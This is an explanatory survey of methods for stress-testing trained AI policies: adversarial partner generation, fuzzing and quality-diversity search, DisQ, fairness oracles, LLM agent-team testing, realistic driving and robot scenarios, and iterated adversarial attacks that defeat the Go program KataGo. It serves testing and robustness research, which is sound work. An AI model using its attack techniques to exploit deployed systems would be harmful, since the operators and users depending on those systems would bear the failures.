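In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) prevent the adversary from learning any new behaviour. They train a generative model on 100,000 recorded games between varied cooperative agents. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner that plays in a particular style. They then freeze the model and let the adversary choose only the numbers. Their method, GOAT, picks the partner with the highest regret, which it estimates as the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent in training.

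Even with the frozen model, an adversary that minimised the agent's score instead of maximising regret kept choosing useless partners, including one that stood still in a corner. Such a partner also scores badly with a copy of itself, so its regret is low and GOAT is unlikely to pick it.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the trained agents with 40 people in two Overcooked kitchens. In the harder kitchen, where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT's agent scored 38% more than the previous best method. In the other, its score did not differ significantly from those of the two strongest alternatives, perhaps because all three were close to the maximum.

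A tester can use the same search on a frozen target policy. The search is less likely than RPG to produce a bizarre partner, but it depends on the recorded games. If every agent in those games circles the kitchen clockwise, the model is unlikely to produce the counterclockwise partner that stopped Lauffer and colleagues' self-play policy.

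## How do software-testing methods find coordination failures with fewer runs?

Agents that trained together can still fail to coordinate when they start from positions that were rare in training. Two robots might collide, for example. Finding such positions takes many simulated runs, and software engineers have long faced a similar problem in choosing which tests to run when they can't run them all.

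### Test cases, oracles and budgets

A test case is one input to the program under test. For a trained policy, it is usually a level. The test budget is the number of runs or hours of computing available. The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Some oracles are simple. For example, a walking robot fails if its body touches the ground. Others are hard to write because nobody knows what the correct behaviour would have been, which testers call the oracle problem.

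Metamorphic testing, like regret, is a way around this problem. It compares runs of the same policy on two related levels. A policy that solves a hard level should also solve an easier version of it. In their Gimitest paper, Gross and colleagues tested this idea on a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They made levels easier by starting the pole closer to upright, and found over 100 cases in which the policy solved the harder level but failed the easier one. This method needs no reference policy, but the tester has to know which changes make a level easier. In football, for example, removing a defender clearly helps the attack, but moving one a few steps may not.

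Kang and colleagues used a third kind of oracle, counting a failure only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same level. This amounts to estimating regret with a single reference policy, so it misses faults that the two policies share.

Gimitest lets a tester use any of these oracles. It runs the tester's code before and after each reset and each time step, so one program can set up a level, change it during the run and check the result.

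### Fuzzing and evolutionary search

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A fuzzer for policies keeps a pool of levels, mutates one of them, runs the policy on the result and decides whether to add the new level to the pool. The original version of MDPFuzz, a widely used fuzzer, kept a level if it led to a sequence of states unlike those in earlier runs. A replication study found that simpler versions without this rule often did better. These versions mainly mutate levels where a small change makes a large difference to the reward.

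CureFuzz measures novelty with two neural networks. One network learns to predict the other's output on the states the policy visits. A large prediction error suggests that the states are new, because the first network hasn't been trained on them.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of levels and uses those on which the policy earns the least reward as parents. Each child takes some of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other, and then a few of those numbers change at random. Novelty search looks for levels on which the policy behaves in new ways, regardless of reward. MAP-Elites selects for both behaviour and reward.

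*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) gave each method 5,000 runs on three single-agent tasks. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing did.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking robot | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
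| Taxi on a grid | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the most dependable method. It found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing with all four descriptors that Mazouni and colleagues tried for the walking robot. Novelty search found between 90% more and about 20% fewer failures than random testing, depending on the descriptor.

In the lunar lander task, MAP-Elites also found almost three times as many kinds of failure as random testing, with kinds defined by the craft's position and speed when it first touched the ground. But the final states of its failed runs were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many places and then hit the same edge of the terrain.

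### Fewer runs or fewer hours?

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues evaluated five purpose-built methods and random testing on single-agent policies. They gave each method 12 hours instead of a fixed number of runs. The table shows four of the six methods on a walking robot and in CARLA, a driving simulator. Mazouni and colleagues had proposed the "Quality-diversity" method.

| Method | Walker: runs | Walker: failures | CARLA: runs | CARLA: failures |
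|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 (1.8%) | 2,377 | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, simplified | 359,301 | 11,945 (3.3%) | 1,909 | 291 (15.2%) |
| Quality-diversity | 131,919 | 7,330 (5.6%) | 2,175 | 195 (9.0%) |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 (1.1%) | 2,217 | 140 (6.3%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in both tasks. On the walker, quality-diversity search found more failures per run but fewer in total because its extra computation left time for less than a third as many runs as random testing.

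This matters less in CARLA because each run takes longer. Random testing needed about 18 seconds per run in the driving simulator, compared with about 0.1 seconds on the walker. A method can therefore spend some time choosing the next level in CARLA without losing many runs, and all four methods completed about 2,000. Multi-agent simulations are often slow too, so the failure rate per run is usually the more relevant figure for them.

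The ranking in CARLA is uncertain because MDPFuzz and quality-diversity search each found widely varying numbers of failures over the five repetitions. MDPFuzz's failures there were also very similar to one another. Kang and colleagues grouped them by the car's behaviour and got 2 groups, compared with an average of 6.2 for random testing. Different methods rarely found failures from the same initial levels, so a tester may gain more by splitting the budget between two methods than by giving it all to the better one.

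All searches guided by reward also struggle with good policies, because the reward may not distinguish a near failure from a comfortable success. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that every successful run of the pole-balancing task earns the same reward, which leaves the search without guidance. Their method starts with the levels that a person would expect to be hardest and spreads the remaining tests evenly over the other levels. It took less than half the testing effort of random testing. For a team that has to spread out over several landmarks, they suggest starting the agents close together, where they are more likely to collide.

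### Why teams cost more to test

Each additional agent adds its own position to the level and multiplies the number of joint actions. Ten outfield footballers with 19 actions each have 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion, possible joint actions at every time step. A failure may depend on what two or three of them do together, so testing each player separately would miss it. Running a whole team also takes more computation than running one agent.

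MASTest, which Xuyan Ma and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to make each run more informative. According to *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026), MASTest keeps a collection of test cases and creates new ones by changing agents' actions at critical moments. It favours cases in which single agents or the whole team behave differently from before, and also takes into account failures and how often a state has come up. It divides the state space into a coarse grid so that comparing runs takes less computation.

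Because the tester changes the action, a resulting failure shows that the team can't recover from a mistake, but not that the team would have made the mistake on its own.

ARTS, by Phan and colleagues, turns a chosen share of the team's agents into antagonists, which leads to varied failures, according to Kang and colleagues. These antagonists may self-sabotage, so the tester still has to check whether a better team could have coped.

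Both methods need a complete run to find out whether a test case was worth running.

### DisQ: comparing the agents' forecasts

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, November 2026) proposed a way to pick out suspicious levels before running them. The method, DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), uses forecasts that some agents already make.

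A Q-value $Q_i(o_i, a)$ is agent $i$'s estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it observes $o_i$, takes action $a$ and then always chooses the action it rates highest. Agents trained by Q-learning act on these estimates, so the highest Q-value at the start of a run is the agent's forecast for that run:

$$Q_i^{\max}(s) = \max_a Q_i(o_i(s), a),$$

where $o_i(s)$ is what agent $i$ observes in state $s$. If all agents trained on one shared reward, their forecasts should be similar. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents,

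$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \big| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \big|,$$

and runs the level only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold λ.

Suppose two agents can each choose among three actions. In one starting state, the first agent's Q-values are 100, 70 and 40, and the second agent's are 20, 15 and 5. Their forecasts are their highest Q-values, 100 and 20, so $D = 80$. In another starting state, the forecasts are 96 and 91, so $D = 5$. If λ is 12, the tester runs the first state and skips the second. Adding a third agent that forecasts 90 in the first state would raise $D$ to 80 + 10 + 70 = 160, so the threshold has to be set separately for each team.

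Gross and colleagues set λ to the 90th percentile of $D$ over 25 random starting states, so that about a tenth of random levels should pass. With so few states, the share that actually passed averaged 12.8% and often lay anywhere between 4% and 25%. They deducted 25 episodes from the test budget for this step, but computing $D$ requires only a simulator reset and one calculation per agent, so a tester could calibrate on thousands of starting states without running any episodes.

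DisQ relies on another method to generate levels. It can filter random levels or work with a genetic algorithm, where levels without a gap get the worst possible score and so don't become parents.

The method needs access to each agent's own Q-value estimates, which many common training methods don't provide. In MAPPO, for example, all agents normally share one network that estimates the value of the whole team's situation, so there are no separate estimates to compare.

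### Where DisQ worked and where it didn't

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four games. In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to go to. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover all landmarks without colliding. In Coin Collector, agents gather coins on a grid. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. The agents either shared one network or had separate ones.

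Each method could consider 25,000 levels. Random testing and the plain genetic algorithm ran all of them, while DisQ ran only those with a gap. A run counted as a failure if its reward fell within the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing of the same policy. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5%, or slightly more where many runs tie. The table shows the share of completed runs that failed in six of the sixteen settings.

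| Game and networks | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
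| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

In the first setting, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, and random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The DisQ version therefore found about four-fifths as many failures in less than a fifth of the runs. The plain genetic algorithm found 2,691 failures but used all 25,000 runs.

In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, the levels DisQ selected at random failed less often than unselected ones, and DisQ removed most of the genetic algorithm's advantage. In Coin Collector, DisQ didn't help with separate networks. With a shared network, the failure rate nearly tripled, but the average reward also rose from 21.4 to 27.6. The search had selected more very good runs as well as more very bad ones. The plain genetic algorithm had the same effect to a smaller degree, so DisQ was probably not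 the cause.

No method had much information to use in Knight Wizard Zombies, because the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7% in Simple Spread with two agents.

DisQ also depends on how well the agents have learned to forecast. In one series of Simple Spread policies with a shared network, the share of its selected random levels that led to failure rose from 2.7% after 10 million training steps to 7.7% after 100 million. A tester can check whether the gap is informative for a given policy by running a few hundred random levels and comparing their gaps with their rewards.

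### When the gap appears

DisQ uses only the first moment of a run, when there is still no sign of many failures. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random levels in each of four settings, recorded the gap throughout each run, and sorted the failures by when the gap first exceeded the threshold.

| Game and networks | At the start | Only later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
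| Simple Spread, 2 agents, shared | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |

About 10% of all levels have a gap at the start, so a figure near 10% in the first column means that the gap does not help predict failure. Even in the best of the four settings, DisQ would have skipped more than three-quarters of the failures, so the levels it skips are not necessarily safe.

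Watching the gap during a run would catch more failures when agents have separate networks. In Simple Spread, the gap exceeded the threshold at some point in 81.8% of failed runs and 37.6% of other runs. With a shared network, the figures were 26.2% and 25.2%, so watching would not have helped. Two agents that share a network can disagree only because they observe different things. Watching the gap also requires starting the run, which gives up part of the saving.

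Gross and colleagues also use the gap to explain why a run failed, saying that the agents had contradictory expectations. One of their own examples makes this doubtful. Two agents in Simple Spread both forecast a reward of about −40, with a gap of 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79. The run scored −83, so each forecast was wrong by almost ten times the gap. The agents mostly agreed with each other, and both were far too optimistic. A gap may only be a sign that the state is unfamiliar to the networks and that none of their estimates are reliable there.

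### Low reward doesn't show who erred

DisQ is meant to find coordination failures, in which the agents' choices don't fit together although each agent does what it considers best. But its oracle measures only low reward, which can also occur because one agent played poorly or the starting position was hard for any team. A run counts as a failure if its reward is in the lowest 5% of the policy's own results, so even a perfect policy would usually have "failures".

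Gross and colleagues checked how often low reward coincided with collisions between agents, an obvious sign of poor coordination. In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, the agents collided in 47.6% of the low-reward runs and 21.7% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Low reward and collisions are related, but more than half of the low-reward runs had no collision.

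The same check casts doubt on DisQ's best result. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the listener ended up closest to a wrong landmark in 99.2% of the low-reward runs and 64.4% of the others, or about 66% of all runs. The game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would be wrong two-thirds of the time. The pair had apparently not learned to communicate. DisQ found the worst runs of a team that didn't work, which is less useful than finding rare lapses in a good one. The gap may even have flagged hard levels, because the listener can see how far it has to travel and the speaker can't.

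To find out which agent erred, a tester could rerun a failed level with one agent at a time replaced by a reference policy. If the team succeeds with a different listener, for example, the original listener was at least part of the problem. If the team still fails, the result is inconclusive, because the replacement may have failed only because it hasn't learned the team's private conventions.

### Oracles for fairness and for language-model teams

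A different oracle can turn up problems that total reward conceals. FairTest, which Wang and Xie published in September 2026, looks for runs in which a team's rewards are very unevenly distributed. If agent $i$ earns $x_i$ and the team has $N$ agents, Jain's fairness index is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i x_i^2},$$

which is 1 when all earn the same and $1/N$ when one agent earns everything. In a chase with three predators, a run failed the test if the index was 0.80 or lower. A genetic algorithm with a learned predictor of unfair runs found 4,523 such failures for one policy, compared with 883 for random testing. MASTest, built to find failures of the whole team, found fewer than random testing in all six settings.

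The comparison is uneven because FairTest exceeds the budget of 18,000 runs that Wang and Xie state for every method. It begins each of its three rounds with 7,500 random runs to generate candidates, and these alone total 22,500. An uneven share of the reward is also not always a mistake, since the best plan may leave one agent with little to do.

The oracle problem takes another form in teams of language-model agents, because their goals are written in ordinary language and scattered through prompts and code. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract a specification from the program, including what each agent should do and when the team should stop. A fuzzer then varies the agents' underlying models, their randomness settings and, where the program allows it, the order in which they speak. It prioritises changes that produce new behaviours or new sequences of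 agents. Two more language-model agents compare the logs with the specification, one to report violations and the other to check the reports.

In 16 open-source applications, this testing method covered 96.9% of the expected sequences of agents and revealed more than 50 previously unknown failures. In one video-making program, an agent was supposed to end the job after producing the video, but a setting barred any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the team got stuck in a loop.

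## How are generated scenarios kept realistic?

A search that can place anything anywhere will find failures, but some of them could never happen in use. TiZero's worst levels raised this doubt, because they scattered the players as no match would. Much of the work on the problem comes from robotics and driving, where a simulated crash may lead a developer to change a real machine. It helps to ask three separate questions about a scenario:

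- **Validity:** can the simulator run it? A car that starts inside a building makes a scenario invalid.
- **Solvability:** could anyone have succeeded? If a lorry swerves across the road two metres ahead, nobody has time to brake.
- **Plausibility:** could it arise in use? A car that spins on the spot until another car hits it is hard to imagine on a real road.

A solvable scenario can be implausible, and a plausible one can be unsolvable, as when a child runs out directly in front of a bumper. High regret is evidence only of solvability. (Usage varies. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, call a driving scenario valid only if the tested car also has a legitimate way to respond.)

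### Searching over rooms and users together

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested a robot arm that helps a person reach for a bottle. The person steers with a joystick, while the robot guesses which bottle they want and moves towards it. The robot ran a planning algorithm, not a trained policy, but the scenario search treated it as a black box.

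A scenario consisted of the bottles' positions and the user's inputs. The simulated user headed for a bottle through five points on a straight line, and the search could shift each point sideways by up to 5 cm. Fitness was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, with a limit of ten seconds.

In the worst scenario, the user pushes the joystick the wrong way throughout. Finding only this scenario would have been useless, because it is easy to find and unlikely to occur. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore used MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of the worst scenario of each kind. The archive's two axes were the user's behaviour and the distance between bottles. The first axis lets a tester see how erratic a user has to be before the robot fails.

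The table compares MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an ordinary optimiser. It gives the share of cells filled and the QD-score after 10,000 scenarios, averaged over five runs.

| Measure of user behaviour | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality, two bottles | 22.3%; 3,464 | 24.8%; 4,540 | 62.8%; 10,128 |
| Deviation from the line, two bottles | 48.4%; 7,782 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 63.0%; 11,216 |
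| Deviation from the line, three bottles | 41.9%; 7,586 | 34.5%; 7,265 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

Random sampling rarely produces a nearly perfect user, because all five shifts must be small. The chance that all five are under 1 cm is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Yet failures with such users are the most informative, because nobody can blame the user for them.

MAP-Elites found a failure in which one bottle stood closely behind another and the user wanted the far one, but the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's cost function, which drops close to a bottle and made the robot overconfident about the nearer one. Removing that drop fixed the failure. The user model also contributed because its inputs weakened near each point on the line. A real user could get the robot moving again by pushing at full strength, but would have to work against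 it. The fault is therefore real, though the simulation exaggerated its effect.

### Repairing scenarios and predicting their outcomes

*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) combines this line of work into one framework that repeatedly chooses parameters, builds the scenario, evaluates it and updates the archive.

To choose continuous parameters such as positions, the framework uses a successor to CMA-ME called CMA-MAE. CMA-ME's ranking by improvement tends to make it leave a promising region too soon. If a cell already holds a solution with a fitness of 99, finding one with 100 counts as an improvement of only 1. CMA-MAE measures improvement against a threshold $t$ for each cell, which moves only part of the way towards each accepted solution's fitness $f$:

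$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f.$$

If $t$ starts at 0 and α is 0.5, five solutions in a row with a fitness of 100 count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Under CMA-ME, the last four would count as zero. This is useful in failure searches, where every run that hits the time limit gets the same score. Thresholds rise fastest in the cells the search visits most, so the search moves on to cells it has visited less.

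The new parameters may describe an invalid scenario, such as two objects in the same place. Instead of restricting the search, the framework repairs its output. An optimisation program looks for valid positions $x_i'$ as close as possible to the proposed positions $x_i$:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i \lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert \quad \text{subject to } x' \text{ being valid}.$$

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* for a task in which a person labels packages while a robot arm stamps them. Repair moved any package outside the work areas to the edge of one, so nothing steered the search toward the middle of those areas. They therefore reduced each scenario's fitness according to how much the repair had changed it.

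Repair makes scenarios valid but not necessarily plausible. In football, for example, it would separate two overlapping players but wouldn't regroup a scattered team. To get more natural environments, Nikolaidis searches the inputs of a generative model trained on human-designed examples, such as Overcooked kitchens, and then repairs its outputs. This makes the kitchens look more like human designs, but doesn't make the simulated cooks behave more like people. He lists realistic human models among future work.

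The last part of the framework reduces the number of simulator runs by using a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a scenario's outcome from its parameters. The search first fills a provisional archive using only these predictions. The simulator then runs some of those scenarios, their true results go into the real archive, and the network trains on them. Early on, the search favors scenarios that the network wrongly rates as severe, and simulating them provides the data to correct those errors.

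Bhatt and colleagues tested two versions of this method with 10,000 simulator runs each. Both had significantly higher QD-scores than MAP-Elites in two of three settings and did not differ significantly from it in the third. In the joystick task, both versions found failures with nearly perfect users and widely spaced objects, where MAP-Elites found none. Predicting and retraining also take time, so the method saved hours only in the packaging task, where a run lasts a couple of minutes.

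Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the failures on a real robot arm to check that they were not simulation artifacts. A person copied the simulated user's movements, so the test shows that the failures are physically possible, but not that people tend to move that way.

### Crashes that a careful driver would avoid

In driving tests, the generator usually controls another car, and it can easily cause a crash by leaving the tested car no way to avoid one. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replay each crash with a model of a careful driver in place of the tested system. The model follows a standard in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The crash counts against the tested system only if the careful driver avoids it, so the driver model works like a reference policy.

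The tested system was a planner built on a diffusion model. The careful driver avoided 88.7% of the crashes from CARS, the generator that Xiao and colleagues developed, compared with 7.3% and 44.8% of those from two earlier generators, STRIVE and SafeSim. Xiao and colleagues present CARS as aiming for avoidable crashes, but the reward formula in their methods section has no term for the careful driver. It rewards a sustained approach followed by a collision, which probably leaves more time to react. A tester could use the careful driver to check crashes from any generator.

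The careful driver can brake but not steer away, so steering may have prevented some of the crashes it fails to avoid. This may explain why its figure for CARS fell to 57.5% at roundabouts.

A reference driver can also be too capable. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, checks whether scenarios are solvable by counting how often a rule-based expert with privileged information crashes. If the expert knows things that the tested car can't observe, a scenario that is hopeless for the tested car may look solvable. Zeng and colleagues avoid a related error. Their method generates an escape route for the tested car, but the route can take the attacker into account only once the attack has begun. Otherwise the car might swerve before the attack was visible.

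### Comparing generated traffic with recorded traffic

Driving researchers can judge a scenario's plausibility against recordings of real traffic, a standard that football simulations lack. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) start from 370 scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and change one car's path. Their generator, SAGE, builds on a network trained to predict how drivers move.

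They fine-tune two copies of this network, one mainly to cause crashes and the other mainly to drive realistically. Both copies learn to prefer any path that respects the map to any path that doesn't. If $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ and $\theta_{\text{real}}$ are the weights of the two copies, the tester can mix them without further training:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

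Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the other car more aggressive. The table compares three settings of λ with the earlier generator CAT and with a simple rule that steers the other car into the tested car's path.

| Generator | Crashes with a replayed driver | Crashes with a trained policy | Penalty for unrealistic behaviour (trained policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, most realistic | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 |
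| SAGE, intermediate | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.50 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.47 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.19 |
| Simple rule | 100% | 65.6% | 2.18 |

The replayed driver repeats a recorded path and can't brake, so the results in the first column don't measure anyone's driving. The trained policy is the better test because it controls a single car using what it learned by reinforcement learning on the recorded scenes. Against it, SAGE caused almost as many crashes as CAT, with a much lower penalty. The simple rule caused far more crashes, but its penalty for physically unrealistic motion was over 110, compared with 2.5 for SAGE.

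SAGE is trained to minimise a realism penalty of this kind, which partly explains its low scores. But when compared directly with recorded traffic at the most aggressive setting, its accelerations were further from the recorded ones than CAT's (a distance of 2.10 against 1.54), its speeds were somewhat closer, and its turning was about equally far off. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds coherent manoeuvres that are merely rare. That may be right, but recorded traffic contains too few rare manoeuvres to test it.

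Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, had 30 licensed drivers rate the plausibility of 40 videos of scenarios that had been hard for three policies trained by reinforcement learning. The average rating was 4.77 out of 5. All 40 videos came from the same generator, so it's unclear how real traffic or a rival method would have scored.

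More convincingly, Liu and colleagues recreated two scenarios with a real automated car on a closed road, 15 times each. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in 73.3% of the tests, and failed to avoid a scooter in 60%. For robot arms, Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose testing the user model as well, by placing the objects as they were in a failure and observing whether people make the movements that caused it.

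In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of a failure before generating more scenarios. Their system records which parts of the camera image influenced the policy, how uncertain the policy was and how abruptly its steering changed. A vision-language model uses these records to diagnose the fault, and a language model designs new scenes that provoke the same fault. In one case, the policy kept accelerating towards a car on the wrong side of the road and braked only at the last moment.

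SPHINX discards scenes that the simulator can't run, that break the laws of physics, or in which background traffic breaks traffic rules. It doesn't compare scenes with recordings. The traffic-rule filter also fits poorly with the tests, because Do and colleagues give a wrong-way driver as an example of what it should exclude, yet wrong-way drivers are one of their five test categories. Real drivers do break rules, so a strict filter would remove plausible dangerous scenes.

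The tested policies were four single-car driving networks, most of which had learned by imitation. Their average success rates across the five categories rose from 22–37% to 86–93% after retraining on SPHINX's scenes, compared with 58–70% after retraining on scenes from the strongest rival method. These figures measure how useful the scenes were for training, not how realistic they were.

### When an implausible failure still matters

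A failure in an implausible scenario can still reveal a real gap in what a policy has learned. The evidence is most convincing when the cause of the failure doesn't depend on the scenario. For example, TiZero's players sprint all the time, wherever they start, and the robot arm's cost function is the same for every arrangement of bottles. Plausibility filters based on recorded traffic can also hide real dangers, because the recordings contain few of the rare events that testers are looking for.

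Bad behaviour in states that never arise does no harm, and a large enough search will probably find such behaviour in any policy. Fixing it may even make the policy worse. Nie and colleagues warn that extremely unlikely behaviour in training scenarios can make a driving policy too cautious.

Realism also depends on who chooses the situation. An opponent who wants to win will seek out a rare position that exposes a weakness, as in the attack on KataGo, but a pedestrian won't seek out rare situations for that reason.

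The most direct way to keep scenarios realistic is to search only states that can be reached in play. In football, the search could start every run at kick-off and mutate the opposing team's actions instead of all players' coordinates, so every position it found would be reachable. But the runs would be much longer, and changing one action early in a match can alter everything that follows, which makes small mutations less useful.

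A less demanding version would save positions from many matches against varied opponents and allow only small changes to them. If the search still found severe failures from these positions, strange starting positions could not be the main explanation. If it found few with the same budget, most of the original failures probably depended on the unrestricted placement, although opponents outside the sample might still cause some of them.

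A tester can also examine a single failure this way. For example, if TiZero passes to an offside teammate in one level, the tester can move all the players step by step towards the most similar saved position and rerun the level at each step. If the bad pass persists until the position looks ordinary, TiZero has a fault that could make it lose a real match. If the bad pass disappears while the players are still scattered, the failure probably matters little in ordinary play.

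## Does retraining on the failures make the policy robust?

A developer with a list of realistic failures can train the policy on them, search again, and repeat until the search finds nothing. The most thorough attempt at this was to defend KataGo, a superhuman Go program, against the cyclic attack, in which the opponent captures a large ring of KataGo's stones.

A retrained policy will usually do better on the failures it trained on, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Testing robustness requires a new search against the retrained policy, by an attacker who can adapt to the defence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran this test on three defences. They regard Go as a favourable case because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well in a zero-sum game doesn't fundamentally conflict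 with being hard to exploit. Even novices can easily learn to stop the cyclic attack.

### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues first ask whether a person could have avoided the program's mistakes. Their test uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who picks the moments in a game when a human of ordinary skill takes over from the program, so the human doesn't have to predict where the program will go wrong. The program is not human-robust if the human consistently and deliberately gets a much better result without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

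Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games against the target while using no more compute per move than the target. Any successful attack gives only an upper bound, because another attack may need less training compute. For a 50% win rate, the target's own training compute is always an upper bound, since repeating its training would produce an equally strong player. Tseng and colleagues therefore also express the attacker's training compute as a share of the target's.

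Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the target's results against an attacker improve as the target searches more before each move. The baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps less against the attacker than against the copy, the target is bad at correcting the mistake the attacker exploits by searching more.

### Training on hand-made positions

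In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The developer raised this share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions of the attack. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker.

According to Tseng and colleagues, retraining that attacker against the defended program raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the program. They give the 92% figure without saying how much KataGo searched, which makes a large difference to the win rate. The table shows their detailed results for cyclic attackers, with KataGo's search again measured in visits per move.

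| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Each defended network faced an attacker retrained to beat it. The last column includes the compute used to train the earlier attackers that each one was built from. With the May 2023 attacker already trained, beating the May 2024 network took only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo.

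The defence worked well against attacks that KataGo had trained on. In February 2024, its developer added positions from the attacker that had beaten the December network to the training data. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 search visits fell from 65% to 3%. The next attacker got KataGo to build a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at the same search level.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

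KataGo may have seen too few kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore started with the undefended 2022 network and alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds. In each defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new network.

Each defence quickly produced a network that won over 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits and generally beat the older attackers too. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the nine attacks.

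The ninth attacker, which the final network never trained against, won 59% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The attacker had trained only against networks using up to 512 visits, so its strategy carried over to much deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without using the networks from earlier rounds, which an outsider would not have. One started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. It still learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final network. The other won 91% at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. A tester who had tried only these two would have concluded that more search solves the problem, which the ninth attacker disproves.

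The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 also did badly, even against networks using just 16 visits. But the ninth attacker beat all the networks from those rounds, so the earlier attackers' failures didn't mean the defence had succeeded. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked.

The 5% figure somewhat understates the attack's compute relative to the defence's, because 21,681 of the 28,296 GPU-days attributed to the final network went into KataGo before the experiment began. The defence added about 6,600 GPU-days, most of them used to train attackers. The outsider's attack used 1,401, about a fifth of that, so attacking still took much less compute than defending.

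Retraining also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended one. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss of strength because they prioritized robustness more than KataGo's developer did.

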